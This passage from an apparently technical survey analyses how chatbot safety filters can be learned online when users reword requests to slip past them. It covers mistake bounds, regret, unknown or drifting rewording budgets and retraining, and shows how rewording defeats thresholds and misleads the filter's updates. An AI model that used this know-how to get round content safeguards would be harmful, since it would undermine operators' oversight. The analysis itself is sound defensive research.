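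1. For every possible request, count the remaining candidates that allow it. Allow the request if they make up at least 1/(D + 2) of those remaining.
2. Let the user respond, then record the submitted request and its true label.
3. If a harmful request got through, remove every candidate that allows the submitted text.
4. If the filter blocked a harmless request, remove every candidate that blocks both the submitted text and all its rewordings.
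5. If the decision was right, change nothing.

The removals never eliminate the perfect filter. When a harmful request gets through, the perfect filter blocks the submitted text, because it blocks every text a harmful user can reach. When the filter blocks a harmless request, the operator is seeing the original text, because users reword a request only if the new wording will pass. The perfect filter allows that original or one of its rewordings.

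With 1,000 candidates on the list and D = 50, each mistake also removes at least 20 candidates. The filter allows any text that at least 20 candidates allow, so a harmful request that gets through removes at least 20 of them. If the filter blocks a harmless request, then at most 19 candidates allow the request, and at most 19 allow each of its rewordings. There are at most 51 of these texts, so at most 51 × 19 = 969 candidates allow at least one of them. The remaining candidates, at least 31, block them all and are removed.

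With a threshold of θ, the first kind of mistake removes at least a share θ of the candidates, and the second removes at least 1 − (D + 1)θ. Setting these two shares equal gives the threshold θ = 1/(D + 2). After M mistakes, at most N(1 − 1/(D + 2))^M candidates are left. This number is at least 1 because the perfect candidate is never removed, so M ≤ (D + 2) ln N. When D = 0, nobody can reword, the threshold is one half, and the algorithm is ordinary halving.

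With N = 1,000 candidates, the halving algorithm makes at most about 10 mistakes on inputs that do not react to the filter. If each request can be reworded in D = 50 ways, D ln N is about 345, and the full bound is 359. Increasing N to a million would only double D ln N, whereas the bound grows in direct proportion to D.

The algorithm needs less knowledge than its description suggests. It only has to list the rewordings of a harmless request that the filter has just blocked, so an operator could work them out case by case, given an upper limit on D. The filter's leaning towards answering may be harder to accept. With 50 rewordings, the filter answers a request even when 98 per cent of the candidates would block it. The bound counts a harmful answer and a needless refusal as one mistake each, but an operator who fears harmful answers far more would be reluctant to gather evidence this way.

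### Why about D mistakes are unavoidable

No cleverer deterministic method can escape the dependence on D. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang prove this with the short question and its D reasons. Because the method is deterministic, an opponent who chooses the users can work out the next filter in advance and pick the worst user for it:

- If the filter allows the short question, the opponent sends a harmful user who starts with some reason j. This user can always get through, if necessary by dropping the reason. Only candidate j would have been wrong.
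- If the filter blocks everything, the opponent sends a harmless user with the short question. The filter refuses, although no candidate would have been wrong.
- If the filter blocks the short question but allows reason j, the opponent sends a harmful user who starts with reason j. Again, only candidate j would have been wrong.

The operator makes a mistake in every round, and each mistake rules out at most one candidate filter. After D − 1 rounds, the operator has made D − 1 mistakes, yet at least one candidate would have made none. With 50 reasons, that is 49 mistakes. If users could not reword their requests, the operator would need only one mistake. It could block everything until it refused a harmless request with a reason attached, and that reason would identify the correct filter.

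A cruder method has a guarantee that doesn't depend on D. The operator deploys one candidate until it makes a mistake, then discards it and deploys the next. A perfect filter never errs while users are responding to it, so it is never discarded, and the method makes at most N − 1 mistakes. With 1,000 candidates the limit is 999, which is lower than (D + 2) ln N once D exceeds about 140.

The number of ways to reword a text request easily exceeds that figure. If each of ten words has three usable synonyms, there are over a million rewordings, and for 1,000 candidates (D + 2) ln N comes to about seven million. Trying the candidates one by one then gives a better guarantee. It can be the best guarantee available, because an opponent with as many reasons as candidates can force N − 1 mistakes. Halving needs only about 10 mistakes for 1,000 candidates because each mistake tests half of them at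 once, but in the worst case this advantage disappears when users can easily reword requests in many ways.

### An exact measure for a given graph

The maximum degree, D, can also greatly overstate the number of mistakes an operator must make. Suppose every user can turn any request into any other, which makes D as large as possible. A filter that allows even one text then admits every user, and a filter that blocks every text admits none, so if a perfect filter exists, users are either all harmless or all harmful. The operator can therefore allow everything until a harmful request gets through and block everything from then on, making at most one mistake. On the same graph, the biased vote could make a separate mistake on every text.

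*Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) replaces the degree with a number that gives the best possible mistake bound for each combination of graph and candidate list. This number adapts the Littlestone dimension, which covers the case without rewording. In that case, an opponent's plan is a tree. Each node is a request, with one branch for when the filter wrongly blocks it and another for when the filter wrongly allows it. The plan works if, for every path down the tree, some candidate would have been right about every request on the path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree, and Littlestone showed in 1988 that it equals the smallest number of mistakes any deterministic method can guarantee.

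With rewording, more can go wrong at each node. A strategic Littlestone tree has these branches below a request x:

- one branch for a harmless user whom the filter blocks at x;
- one branch for each text v that a user can send from x, including x itself, for a harmful user who gets through with v.

The test for whether a candidate fits a path also depends on the kind of mistake. After a wrong refusal, the operator knows the original request, so the candidate must admit a user who starts there. After a wrong answer, the operator knows only v, so the candidate must keep out a user who starts from at least one of the original requests that could have led to v. The Strategic Littlestone Dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path has a candidate that fits it.

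With only three reasons, the earlier example is small enough to work through. Filter A allows only reason A, filter B only reason B, and filter C only reason C. The short question goes at the top of the tree.

| Mistake | Candidates that still fit |
|---|---|
| harmless user blocked with the short question | A, B, C |
| harmful user gets through with the short question | A, B, C |
| harmful user gets through with reason A | B, C |
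| harmful user gets through with reason B | A, C |
| harmful user gets through with reason C | A, B |

At least two candidates survive any first mistake. If every node of the second level also has the short question, at least one candidate survives any two mistakes, so the tree can be two levels deep. It can't have a third level, because after harmful users have got through with reasons A and B, only filter C is left, and a third harmful user with reason C would contradict it. Starting from one of the longer versions doesn't make the tree any deeper, because a harmless user blocked there identifies the perfect filter at once. The dimension is therefore 2, while the classical Littlestone dimension is 1. With 50 reasons, the dimension here would be 49 instead of 2, which is exactly the number of mistakes that the opponent can force.

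Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang prove that the Strategic Littlestone Dimension always equals the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic method can guarantee when a perfect filter exists. The opponent can force that many mistakes by following the tree. If the filter blocks everything within reach of the current node, the opponent takes the branch for a wrong refusal. Otherwise, the opponent takes the branch for some text that the filter allows. Only at the end does the opponent choose the harmful users' original requests, picking ones that fit the surviving candidate. Nothing in the log contradicts this choice, because the operator never saw the originals.

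The method that achieves the bound keeps every candidate that fits the log. It allows a text if a harmful user getting through with that text would lower the dimension of the remaining list, so a wrongly allowed request always lowers the dimension. A wrong refusal also lowers it. Otherwise, every branch below the blocked request would lead to a tree as deep as the original, and joining these trees at that request would give a tree one level deeper, which contradicts the definition of the dimension. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1.

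With three reasons, the method starts by blocking the short question and allowing all three longer versions, then stops accepting each reason that a harmful user exploits. It makes at most two mistakes. The biased vote uses the same filters, so it is also optimal in this case, although its general bound allows five mistakes.

The new measure discounts parts of the graph where rewording is so free that there is little to learn. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang attach a large cluster of fully interchangeable texts to a separate, smaller graph. The cluster increases D, and therefore every bound based on D, but adds at most one actual mistake. They also consider random graphs in which any filter may be the right one. Here the operator can use an ordinary blocklist, allowing everything at first and then blocking the exact text of each harmful request that gets through. In the realizable setting, this never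 wrongly refuses a harmless user, because the perfect filter also blocks every text on the list and still allows some other wording that the user can switch to. The number of mistakes is at most the number of texts. This limit is better than the degree-based bounds when the graph is dense, but it is of no use for language.

An operator could not run the optimal method on real text, since the method has to recompute the dimension for every possible request after each mistake. The theorem is more useful for judging simpler methods, because it gives the mistake bound they have to match.

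### When no candidate is perfect

A chatbot's operator can't assume the list contains a perfect filter, since a nurse and a poisoner may type the same question. In this agnostic setting, removing a candidate after one mistake would soon leave none. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang start each candidate with a weight of 1 and divide that weight by e (about 2.7) whenever the earlier algorithm would have removed the candidate. The filter allows a text if the candidates that allow it hold at least 1/(D + 2) of the total weight.

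A candidate loses weight only if it would have been wrong about that user. Some errors go unnoticed, since the operator doesn't know the original of a harmful request that got through, but this only leaves a candidate with more weight than it deserves. The best candidate, with OPT mistakes, therefore keeps a weight of at least e^(−OPT), while each of the operator's mistakes shrinks the total by a fraction of order 1/D. Comparing the two gives a limit of e(D + 2)(ln N + OPT) mistakes. (The proof counts only part of the weight that each mistake removes. A full count replaces the leading e with about 1.6.)

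Without rewording, the corresponding bound is a constant multiple of OPT + ln N. Multiplying ln N by D adds a fixed number of mistakes, but multiplying OPT by D adds more as the number of users grows. With 50 rewordings and the tighter constant, the bound allows the operator about 82 mistakes for each one the best candidate makes. If the best candidate is wrong about more than 1.2 per cent of users, the bound exceeds the number of users and so guarantees nothing.

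A better analysis can't improve these bounds much. The opponent in the lower-bound example can continue past D − 1 rounds and force a mistake in every round. Each round counts against at most one of the D candidates, so the best candidate is wrong in at most 1/D of the rounds. With 50 reasons, there is a sequence of users on which the operator's filter errs every time, while the best fixed filter errs on at most 2 per cent of them.

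For text, where D might be a million, the biased vote's guarantee would be useful only if the best filter were wrong about fewer than one user in 1.6 million. An operator could instead always deploy the candidate with the fewest mistakes recorded while in use. No candidate can then accumulate more than OPT + 1 recorded mistakes, so the total stays below N(OPT + 1). This replaces the factor of a million with N, here 1,000, but the bound is still too large to be useful if the best filter errs on 1 per cent of ambiguous questions.

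Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang improve the other part of the bound. Writing S for the Strategic Littlestone Dimension, T for the number of users and D′ for the largest number of texts that users can turn into the same text, they prove a Stackelberg regret of order

D·OPT + D·S·(ln T + ln D′).

The bound no longer depends on the number of candidates, so it can hold even for an infinite list. The operator simulates a large collection of learners, each running the optimal method from the realizable setting. Each learner starts with a guess about which rounds, at most S, that method would get wrong, and about the original request behind the submitted text in each of those rounds. At least one learner has every guess right, and it makes at most S more mistakes than the best filter. The operator then takes a weighted vote over all the learners.

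The new bound improves on the older one only when the list of candidates is very large. With 1,000 candidates, ln N is 6.9, but with a million users and D′ = 50, the new multiplier is at least 17.7, so the older bound is better, ignoring constants. If S were 3, the operator would also have to simulate about 2 × 10²² learners. The D·OPT term is unchanged, and the lower bound shows that this is unavoidable.

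### What rewording costs, and what seeing the original would save

To measure the effect of rewording, *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) compares the best mistake bounds with and without it for the same list of filters. When nobody rewords, the best bound is L, the list's classical Littlestone dimension. The paper shows that if L and D are both finite, a mistake bound also exists with rewording. The size of that bound depends on when the operator sees the original request.

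| What the operator sees | Mistakes some method guarantees | Mistakes no deterministic method can avoid in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| the original, before setting the filter | order L log D | L log₂ D |
| the original, but only afterwards | order L·D log D | L(D − 1) |
| only the submitted request | order L·D log D | L(D − 1) |

With D = 64, the unavoidable factor is 6 when the operator sees the original request in advance and 63 otherwise. Advance knowledge helps because the operator can give each person a filter that allows either only their original text or nothing, so nobody can gain by rewording.

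Another construction by Cohen and colleagues shows that rewording can lead to more mistakes even when the operator sees each original request before deciding. It has six plain questions, each with 64 rewordings, and 64 candidate filters numbered in binary with six digits. Candidate j allows the j-th rewording of question i if the i-th digit of its number is 1, and it blocks everything else. Without rewording, one mistake is enough to identify the correct candidate, because the first harmless request that the filter refuses reveals j. When users start with the plain questions and can reword them, a user with question i gets through under the half of the candidates whose i-th digit is 1. Either decision by the operator can be wrong, and each mistake rules out only half of the remaining candidates, so finding j can take six mistakes.

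Learning the user's original request afterwards does not reduce the number of mistakes in the worst case. In the example with the short question and its reasons, an operator who later learns that a harmful user started with reason 12 can discard only candidate 12, so the opponent still forces D − 1 mistakes. Follow-up interviews with users would therefore not improve the worst-case guarantee, even if they helped in practice.

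Cohen and colleagues handle the case where the operator never sees original requests by running weighted copies of an ordinary learning method. When a harmful request gets through, every copy that allowed it is corrected and loses half its weight. When the filter blocks a harmless request, the operator knows that the perfect filter allows that text or one of its rewordings, but not which. Each copy that blocked all of them splits into up to D + 1 new copies, each taught that a different wording should have passed. One line of copies therefore always receives the right corrections. The resulting bound nearly closes the gap Ahmadi, Blum and Yang left between an upper limit of order D ln N and a lower limit of order D, but it helps mainly when the list is infinite. With D = 64, its constants bring the limit to roughly 1,250 L, so even when L is 1, the biased vote has the better guarantee until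 the list passes a hundred million candidates.

A chatbot's operator normally sets the filter before the user writes anything, so chatbots usually belong in the last row of the table. The operator comes closest to advance knowledge when a user retries within one conversation, because the operator can then compare the refused first message with the second. If the first message was the original request, the operator could use it to judge the new wording, but a user who expects a refusal may disguise the first message too. The theorem doesn't cover retries directly, since it assumes that users know the filter and send a single request.

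The number of possible rewordings matters much less if users arrive at random from a fixed population and the operator can separate training from deployment. The operator allows everything during training, so nobody has a reason to reword, and then picks the filter that would have made the fewest mistakes if users had reworded those original requests in response to it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of training users needed grows with the logarithm of D. Going from 50 rewordings to a million would multiply it by less than four, constants aside, so this is the only guarantee here that could be useful for natural language. It doesn't cover mistakes made during training, when a chatbot would answer every harmful request. Blocking everything during training instead would mean refusing everyone. Either way, the guarantee no longer holds if users after training come from a different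 population.

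## When rephrasing costs are unknown or change

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that the operator knows how far users will go in rewording a request. In the one-score example, requests below 0.5 are harmful, users can raise a score by 0.2, and a threshold of 0.7 makes no mistakes. If users can instead raise a score by 0.3, a harmful request that starts at 0.45 can reach 0.75 and pass. If they can raise it by only 0.1, a harmless request that starts at 0.55 can reach only 0.65, so the filter blocks it. The right threshold is 0.5 plus the amount by which users can raise a score, so it becomes 0.8 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, even though the original requests haven't changed.

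All users may share one rephrasing budget that the operator does not know, or each user may have a different unknown budget. In a worst-case analysis, an opponent picks a new cost for every user. Costs may also drift steadily, for instance as paraphrasing tools improve. Researchers have proved guarantees for all cases except steady drift.

### A mistake has two possible causes

Suppose a harmful request gets through the 0.7 threshold with a submitted score of exactly 0.70. The budget may be 0.3 and the request's original score 0.45. Or the budget may be 0.2 after all, the original score 0.52, and the operator's line between harmful and harmless too low. The log entry is the same in both cases. With a single score this hardly matters, because the operator should raise the threshold in either case.

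With several features, the two explanations call for different corrections, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that confusing them can make the filter worse. Suppose a filter has weights of (1, 0), the best filter has weights of (0.8, 0.6), and the operator believes the budget is 0.2 when it is actually 0.5. A harmful request that started at (−0.3, 0.3) is rephrased to (0.2, 0.3), exactly on the threshold, and gets through. The strategic perceptron moves it back by 0.2 and subtracts the resulting surrogate, (0, 0.3), from the weights. The best filter scores the original request at −0.06, on the harmful side, but scores the surrogate at 0.18, on the harmless side, so the correction turns the weights away from the best ones. If the operator had known the budget, the perceptron would have recovered the original request exactly, and the correction would have helped.

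### One unknown budget for everyone

Ahmadi and colleagues solve this case by running the strategic perceptron with a guessed budget α′ and watching for signs that the guess is wrong. The operator sees only submitted requests and their labels. As before, r is the distance from the origin to the farthest original request and ρ is the margin.

- If the guess is too low by at most ρ/2, the algorithm still works. After the operator moves a harmful request back, it is at most ρ/2 ahead of where it started, so half the margin remains. The filter makes at most 4(r + α′ + ρ/2)²/ρ² mistakes.
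- If the guess is too high, some users who start between zero and the threshold cannot reach it. They send scores that would be impossible if the guess were right, and a single such score proves the guess too high. Until one appears, the filter makes at most (r + α′)²/ρ² mistakes.
- If the guess is too low by more than ρ/2, no single log entry gives it away. The operator finds out only when the mistakes exceed the limit for an acceptable guess.

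The operator can tell whether a guess is too high or too low, so it can run a binary search over budgets spaced ρ/2 apart. With r = 1 and ρ = 0.1 there are about 20 candidates, so five guesses are enough. An acceptable guess of 0.2 allows 625 mistakes, compared with 144 if the operator knows the budget is 0.2. The bound for the whole search is of order (r²/ρ²) ln(r/ρ), so not knowing the budget increases the bound by a constant and a logarithmic factor. The operator does not need to know the margin either. It can start from a large guess and halve it whenever the mistakes exceed the limit for that guess, which leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

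The method does not work when costs differ between features. In that case, the operator has to know which feature users will change, and the tie-breaking step that determines this needs accurate costs. Ahmadi and colleagues can handle unknown costs of this kind only when users can change a single feature.

The search would also be fragile on text, because a single user who finds no wording that passes can leave a score in the forbidden gap, which rules out every higher guess. An operator would do better to wait for many such scores, but the proof would then need a model of how often users fail.

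When the operator describes rewording by a manipulation graph, not knowing the cost means not knowing which graph is right. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang assume that the true graph belongs to a known family of K graphs. With T users, their bound on Stackelberg regret is of order

D·(OPT + S·(ln T + ln D′) + ln K).

This is the earlier bound for a known graph with ln K added inside the brackets, but the other quantities also change. D now counts the rewordings of a request across all the graphs combined. S, the Strategic Littlestone Dimension, and D′, the largest number of texts that users can turn into the same text, each take their highest value over the family. With a thousand graphs, ln K adds only 6.9, but D would rise from 50 to 50,000 if each graph allowed 50 rewordings that no other graph allowed.

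Part of this loss is unavoidable. Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang cite an example by Cohen and colleagues with about n graphs and n candidate filters, in which every deterministic method makes a number of mistakes proportional to n. An operator who knew the right graph would make at most one mistake, because the dimension is 1 for every graph in the family.

### Budgets that differ between users

When budgets differ, a perfect filter may not exist. In the one-score example, a user's reach is their original score plus their own budget. A perfect threshold must be above the reach of every harmful user and no higher than the reach of any harmless one. If harmful requests score up to 0.45, harmless ones start at 0.55, and either kind of user may have any budget in the range, then a perfect threshold exists only when the largest and smallest budgets differ by less than 0.1, which is twice the margin. If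 the most determined users are mostly harmful, even a small spread in budgets does damage.

The guarantee from Ahmadi and colleagues requires a narrower spread of budgets. The operator has to know the lowest budget, and no user's budget may exceed it by more than half the margin. With a margin of 0.1 and a lowest budget of 0.20, for example, budgets may go up to 0.25. The strategic perceptron then uses the lowest budget as its guess for everyone, so the case of a slightly low guess covers every user. The printed bound for this case omits a square that appears in the proposition used to derive it.

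*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) drops the limit on the spread. It assumes that each user has a personal budget the operator never learns, and that at least one of N candidate filters classifies every user correctly. The results depend on what the operator sees.

| What the operator sees, besides the decision and the label | Mistakes in the worst case | Users needed for training if they arrive at random |
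|---|---|---|
| the original before setting the filter, and the submitted request afterwards | order ln N | order ln N, up to a smaller factor |
| both, but only afterwards | order N, given enough users | at most order (ln N)², if the final filter may combine candidates |
| only the submitted request | order N | unknown; about N for methods that learn only from mistakes |
| neither | order N | about N |

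The method behind the first row does not use the budget. For each remaining candidate, the operator measures the distance from the user's original request to the nearest text that the candidate allows, then deploys the candidate with the median distance. If five candidates remain, with distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the operator deploys the one at 0.2. If a harmful user gets through, that user's budget is at least 0.2, so the candidates at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would have failed. If the filter blocks a harmless user, that user's budget is below 0.2, so the candidates at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would have failed. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining candidates, as in ordinary halving.

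If the operator sees the original request only afterwards, it cannot choose the median candidate for that user. In the earlier example of the short question, with one candidate for each of N reasons, an opponent can again make any deterministic method err on each of the first N − 1 users. Picking a remaining candidate at random delays the mistakes. With 1,000 candidates, the expected number of mistakes over the first 1,000 users is at most 166, but given enough users the total can still approach N.

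A chatbot's operator is normally in the third row of the table. Shao and colleagues point out that the order-N limit on mistakes already applied there when the operator knew which rewordings were possible. Trying the candidates one by one still matches that limit because it doesn't require knowing the budgets. In the worst case, then, the mistakes come mainly from not seeing the original requests, and not knowing the budgets adds few more.

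The loss is clearer when users arrive at random. If users have personal budgets, the operator can still learn their original requests by allowing everything during a training period. But this doesn't show how far each user would have changed their request to get an answer, so the operator cannot work out what any stricter filter would have done.

The good result in the first row also depends on measuring rewording by a distance that is the same for everyone. A user with a larger budget can then do everything that a user with a smaller one can do from the same starting point. Shao and colleagues prove that without this nesting, the worst case is close to order N even when the operator sees the original in advance. Chatbot users' abilities are probably not nested, since one user may know the clinical vocabulary for a question about drugs but be unable to turn it into a scene from a novel, while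 another can write the scene but doesn't know the vocabulary.

### Costs that an opponent picks for each user

The biased vote from the previous section can handle arbitrary differences between users if the operator has a list of every rewording that anyone might use, with at most D rewordings per request. Only the rule for a wrongly blocked request changes. The operator now removes every candidate that blocks both the request and all of its listed rewordings that the current filter blocks.

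The perfect filter remains a candidate because it allows some text the user could have submitted, and the current filter must block that text, or the user would have passed. By the same count as before, each mistake removes at least 1/(D + 2) of the candidates. The limit of (D + 2) ln N mistakes therefore holds even if an opponent chooses each user's possible rewordings, provided that one filter is right about everyone. But D must now be the largest number of rewordings available to any user.

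Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang also run the vote on an overestimate of what users can do, and they extend it to cases where no graph in their family is right for every user. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound grows by about D for each mistake the best filter makes and for each user whose actual set of rewordings differs from the set in the best fixed graph. With D = 50, the bound guarantees nothing once that graph is wrong for about 2 per cent of users. A single extra rewording makes the graph wrong for a user, even if that rewording would never have changed the decision.

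#### Smooth costs

An older approach avoids lists of rewordings by making assumptions about the shape of the cost. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, let an opponent choose both the original request and the cost function for every user, as long as the choice does not react to the operator's filters. The operator learns neither. (Podimata's survey describes these users as homogeneous, but the paper lets the cost function differ from user to user.)

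These are the users from the first section who want the highest score they can get, whether or not they pass. Only the harmful ones reword. The cost must depend only on the change made, be positive for every real change, and be convex, which means that going halfway costs at most half as much as going all the way. Scaling up a change by some factor must also multiply its cost by that factor raised to a fixed power greater than 1. Squared distance qualifies, since doubling the change quadruples the cost.

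These conditions make the operator's loss convex in the weights w, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Suppose a change m costs |m|²/2. The user maximises w·m − |m|²/2, which gives m = w, and the score of an original request x becomes w·x + |w|². The first term is linear in w and the second is convex, so the score is convex in w. Logistic loss and hinge loss, the usual substitutes for a mistake count, are convex functions of the score. For harmful users they rise with the score, so they are also convex in w. For harmless users they fall with the score, so convexity can fail if harmless users reword too.

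The operator can't calculate which way to adjust the weights after a harmful request, because it doesn't know how the user would have responded to a slightly different filter. Dong and colleagues therefore nudge the weights in a random direction before each user arrives. They then multiply the resulting loss by that direction and a constant, which on average gives the slope of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. After a harmless request, the operator can compute the slope exactly.

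If harmful users make up a steady share of the traffic, the expected Stackelberg regret after T users is of order √d·T^(3/4), where d is the number of features. If there are no harmful users, it is of order √T. With harmful users, the average excess loss per user shrinks as T^(−1/4), so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many users. If the operator knew each user's cost function and it was smooth like the squared distance, it could recover the original request by working out m and subtracting it from the submitted one. The regret would then be of order √T even with harmful users, and making the average excess loss ten times smaller would take only 100 times as many users.

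The running example doesn't meet these conditions because its cost is proportional to distance, a power of exactly 1. Dong and colleagues show that when score-maximising users face such a cost, they either don't move or gain without limit by moving ever further. In the running example, the fixed value of an answer prevents unlimited gains, but it also makes users' response jump at the edge of the budget. A chatbot that gave fuller answers to safer-looking requests would be closer to the smooth model than one that either answers or refuses.

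#### Bounded but unknown responses

Chen and colleagues keep the jump and count actual mistakes. Their users may pursue any goal, which the operator doesn't know and which may change each time, but they can move a request at most a distance δ, which the operator does know. In this setting, the hinge loss is not convex in the filter. In an example from the paper, two filters have hinge losses of 0.99 and 0.875 on the same user, while the filter halfway between them has a loss of at least 0.95, above their average of 0.93.

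Their algorithm, Grinder, uses each submitted request to learn about other filters. Suppose users can move a score by at most 0.05 and the operator sees a submitted score of 0.70. The original score was between 0.65 and 0.75, so under any filter this user would have submitted a score between 0.60 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.60 or lower would have allowed the request, and one above 0.80 would have blocked it. The operator learns nothing about the thresholds in between. With a limit of 0.2, the operator learns nothing about any threshold above 0.30. An operator who knew that users wanted only to pass, and knew their common budget, could learn much more, because any submitted score other than the threshold would be an original.

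Grinder divides the space of all linear filters into regions where all filters have had the same estimated losses so far. It picks a region at random, favouring those with low estimated losses, and deploys a random filter from it. After each response, it cuts the regions along the edges of the uninformative zone and updates those outside it. Its Stackelberg regret is of order √T, times logarithmic factors that grow as the smallest region shrinks. This improves on T^(3/4), and Chen and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound. Their proof assumes users never reword, so the √T comes from noisy labels and would remain if everyone were honest.

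Grinder is mainly a proof that such regret is possible. It needs the volumes of high-dimensional regions, which are intractable to compute exactly, and its running time grows as T^d even with a fast subroutine for volumes. In Chen and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 rounds with two features, Grinder beat a standard method that learns only about the filter it deploys, but Grinder's results worsened as δ grew.

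Minimising external regret can lead an operator to choose the worse filter, as in the example of filters A and B in the first section. An operator who doesn't know the costs may still be tempted to minimise it, because calculating it requires only the log.

### Costs that drift

For chatbots, the most likely change is that rewording becomes steadily easier. Shao and colleagues already list ChatGPT among the tools that students might use to get a better grade than their ability warrants. Someone whose request is refused can ask another language model for twenty paraphrases. This saves effort, but it doesn't help if the reworded question gets a less useful answer, so the change in the budget depends on how much of the cost was effort. None of these papers measures that share. If, for example, 3 of the 5 units of cost per point of score were effort and the other 2 were lost usefulness, removing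 the effort would raise the budget from 0.2 to 0.5. With a budget above 0.5, no threshold would work, because a harmful request scoring just below 0.5 could reach the top of the scale.

No theorem in the work discussed here covers steady drift. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) measures regret against the best fixed strategy, and under drift that standard is too easy to meet. Suppose half of all users have harmful requests at 0.45, half have harmless ones at 0.55, and the budget rises evenly from 0.2 to 0.4 over a year. A threshold equal to 0.5 plus the current budget makes no mistakes. The best fixed threshold, 0.8, blocks the harmless users until the budget reaches 0.25 and admits the harmful ones once it reaches 0.35. It is wrong about half the users for half the year, so an operator could misjudge a quarter of users and still have no Stackelberg regret.

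A useful guarantee would compare the operator with a filter that can change over time. The mistake bounds for unknown graphs don't provide this, because they grow with each user whose options differ from those in the best fixed graph. If a new tool adds one rewording to every request, that could include every user from then on. Grinder's inferences become false once users can move further than δ.

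The strategic perceptron comes closer. Its best weights depend on the original requests, which don't change when rewording becomes easier, and its proof uses only the budget at the time of each correction. If the operator could keep its estimate between the true budget and half a margin below it, the limit of 4(r + α + ρ/2)²/ρ² mistakes would hold for the whole period, with α as the highest budget reached. But the operator would have to notice when the budget changes. A binary search doesn't help, because the budget may move into the half of the range that the search has already discarded.

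The log also gives better evidence of small budgets than of large ones. A blocked request shows that the user's budget was too small to cover the distance to the threshold, but no single entry shows that a budget was large, because a request on the threshold may have started there. An operator therefore sees directly when rewording has come to take more effort. When it comes to take less, as language models should make happen, the algorithm reacts only after hundreds of extra mistakes, some of which may have moved the weights in the wrong direction.

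If similar users arrive steadily, the operator could instead watch the highest score among blocked requests. At a threshold of 0.7, this score is just under 0.5 when the budget is 0.2, and it drops to just under 0.4 when the budget reaches 0.3. A worst-case proof can't rely on this drop, since an opponent may send nobody who starts between 0.4 and 0.5. The score also misleads when budgets differ, because it depends on the least persistent users, while the threshold needs to be high enough to block the most persistent harmful users.

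The approach of Dong and colleagues may be the most direct way to prove a theorem about changing costs. Their loss is convex whatever a user's cost, so it stays convex when costs drift. In ordinary online learning with convex losses, similar proofs let the comparator move by adding a term to the bound that grows with the total distance it travels. That distance would stay short if costs changed slowly in one direction. Dong and colleagues don't prove such a result, and it would still apply only to users who maximise their score and to populations in which harmless users never reword.

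### Users who plan ahead

All these results assume that users are short-sighted, but people who use a chatbot every day may care about tomorrow's filter. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the operator lowers it by 0.05 after each wrongly blocked harmless request. A user whose harmless requests always start at 0.55 can reword to 0.70 and keep 0.25 of the value of an answer. If the user refuses to reword once, the request is blocked, but the operator sees the mistake and lowers the threshold to 0.65. From then on the user can reword to 0.65 and keep 0.5 of the value at each visit. The user loses 0.25 once and gains 0.25 at every later visit, so refusing is worthwhile for anyone who values the next visit more than half as much as the current one. Users with harmful requests also benefit from the lower threshold.

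The user's refusal to reword also makes the operator's estimate of rephrasing costs wrong. If a request scores 0.55 and is blocked under a threshold of 0.7, this seems to show that the user's budget is below 0.15, although it is still 0.2.

Haghtalab and co-authors (2022), whom Shao and colleagues cite for their model of users who consider future visits, respond by making the learner slow to react. Suppose a user values each visit at a fraction g of the one before, and the operator ignores what the user sends until D further visits have passed. The user can then gain at most g^D/(1 − g) answers' worth of value by misleading the operator. With g = 0.9 and a delay of 50 visits, that is about 0.05. The user may still depart from the best response, but only when doing so loses them less than 0.05 today. With a rephrasing cost of 5 per point of score, the budget of 0.2 becomes a range from about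 0.19 to 0.21, which is narrow enough for the methods that tolerate small differences between users.

Delay makes it harder for an operator to also track a drifting budget. The longer the operator waits before using a log entry, the more likely it is that rewording has become easier since the user wrote the request.

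## Retraining in rounds on the requests a filter attracts

Most of the methods so far correct the filter after each mistake. An operator can instead deploy a filter, collect and label a batch of requests without changing it, train a new filter on that batch, and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes such retraining as the usual response when data shift, and gives the first conditions under which it converges when people are gaming a classifier. Retraining needs no estimate of the rephrasing budget and no list of possible rewordings. Its weakness is that users wrote each batch for the old filter and will write differently for the new one.

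### Stable filters and best filters

In the earlier one-score filter example, there are 100 equally common original scores from 0.00 to 0.99. Requests below 0.50 are harmful, and users can raise a score by up to 0.20. A threshold of 0.70 makes no mistakes. After each batch, the operator switches to the threshold that would have made the fewest mistakes on that batch, but keeps the current one if no other would have made fewer.

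The operator starts by allowing everything, so nobody rewords and a threshold of 0.50 separates the first batch perfectly. Once the operator deploys that threshold, harmful requests that start between 0.30 and 0.49 move up to 0.50 and pass. These make up 20 per cent of all requests, and harmless requests that score exactly 0.50 make up 1 per cent. On this second batch, a threshold of 0.51 would have been wrong only about those harmless requests. When the operator deploys it, users reword to 0.51 instead, and the new threshold is wrong about 19 per cent of requests.

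| Threshold in use | Harmful requests that pass (share of all requests) | Harmless requests scoring exactly at the threshold | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 0.51 | 19% | 2% | 0.52 |
| 0.59 | 11% | 10% | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 11% | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 21% | 0.70 |

Raising the threshold above 0.60 would seem to correct mistakes on 10 per cent of requests but introduce mistakes on 11 per cent, so the operator stops at 0.60. The filter continues to misjudge about a tenth of requests, and retraining on its log never raises the threshold to 0.70.

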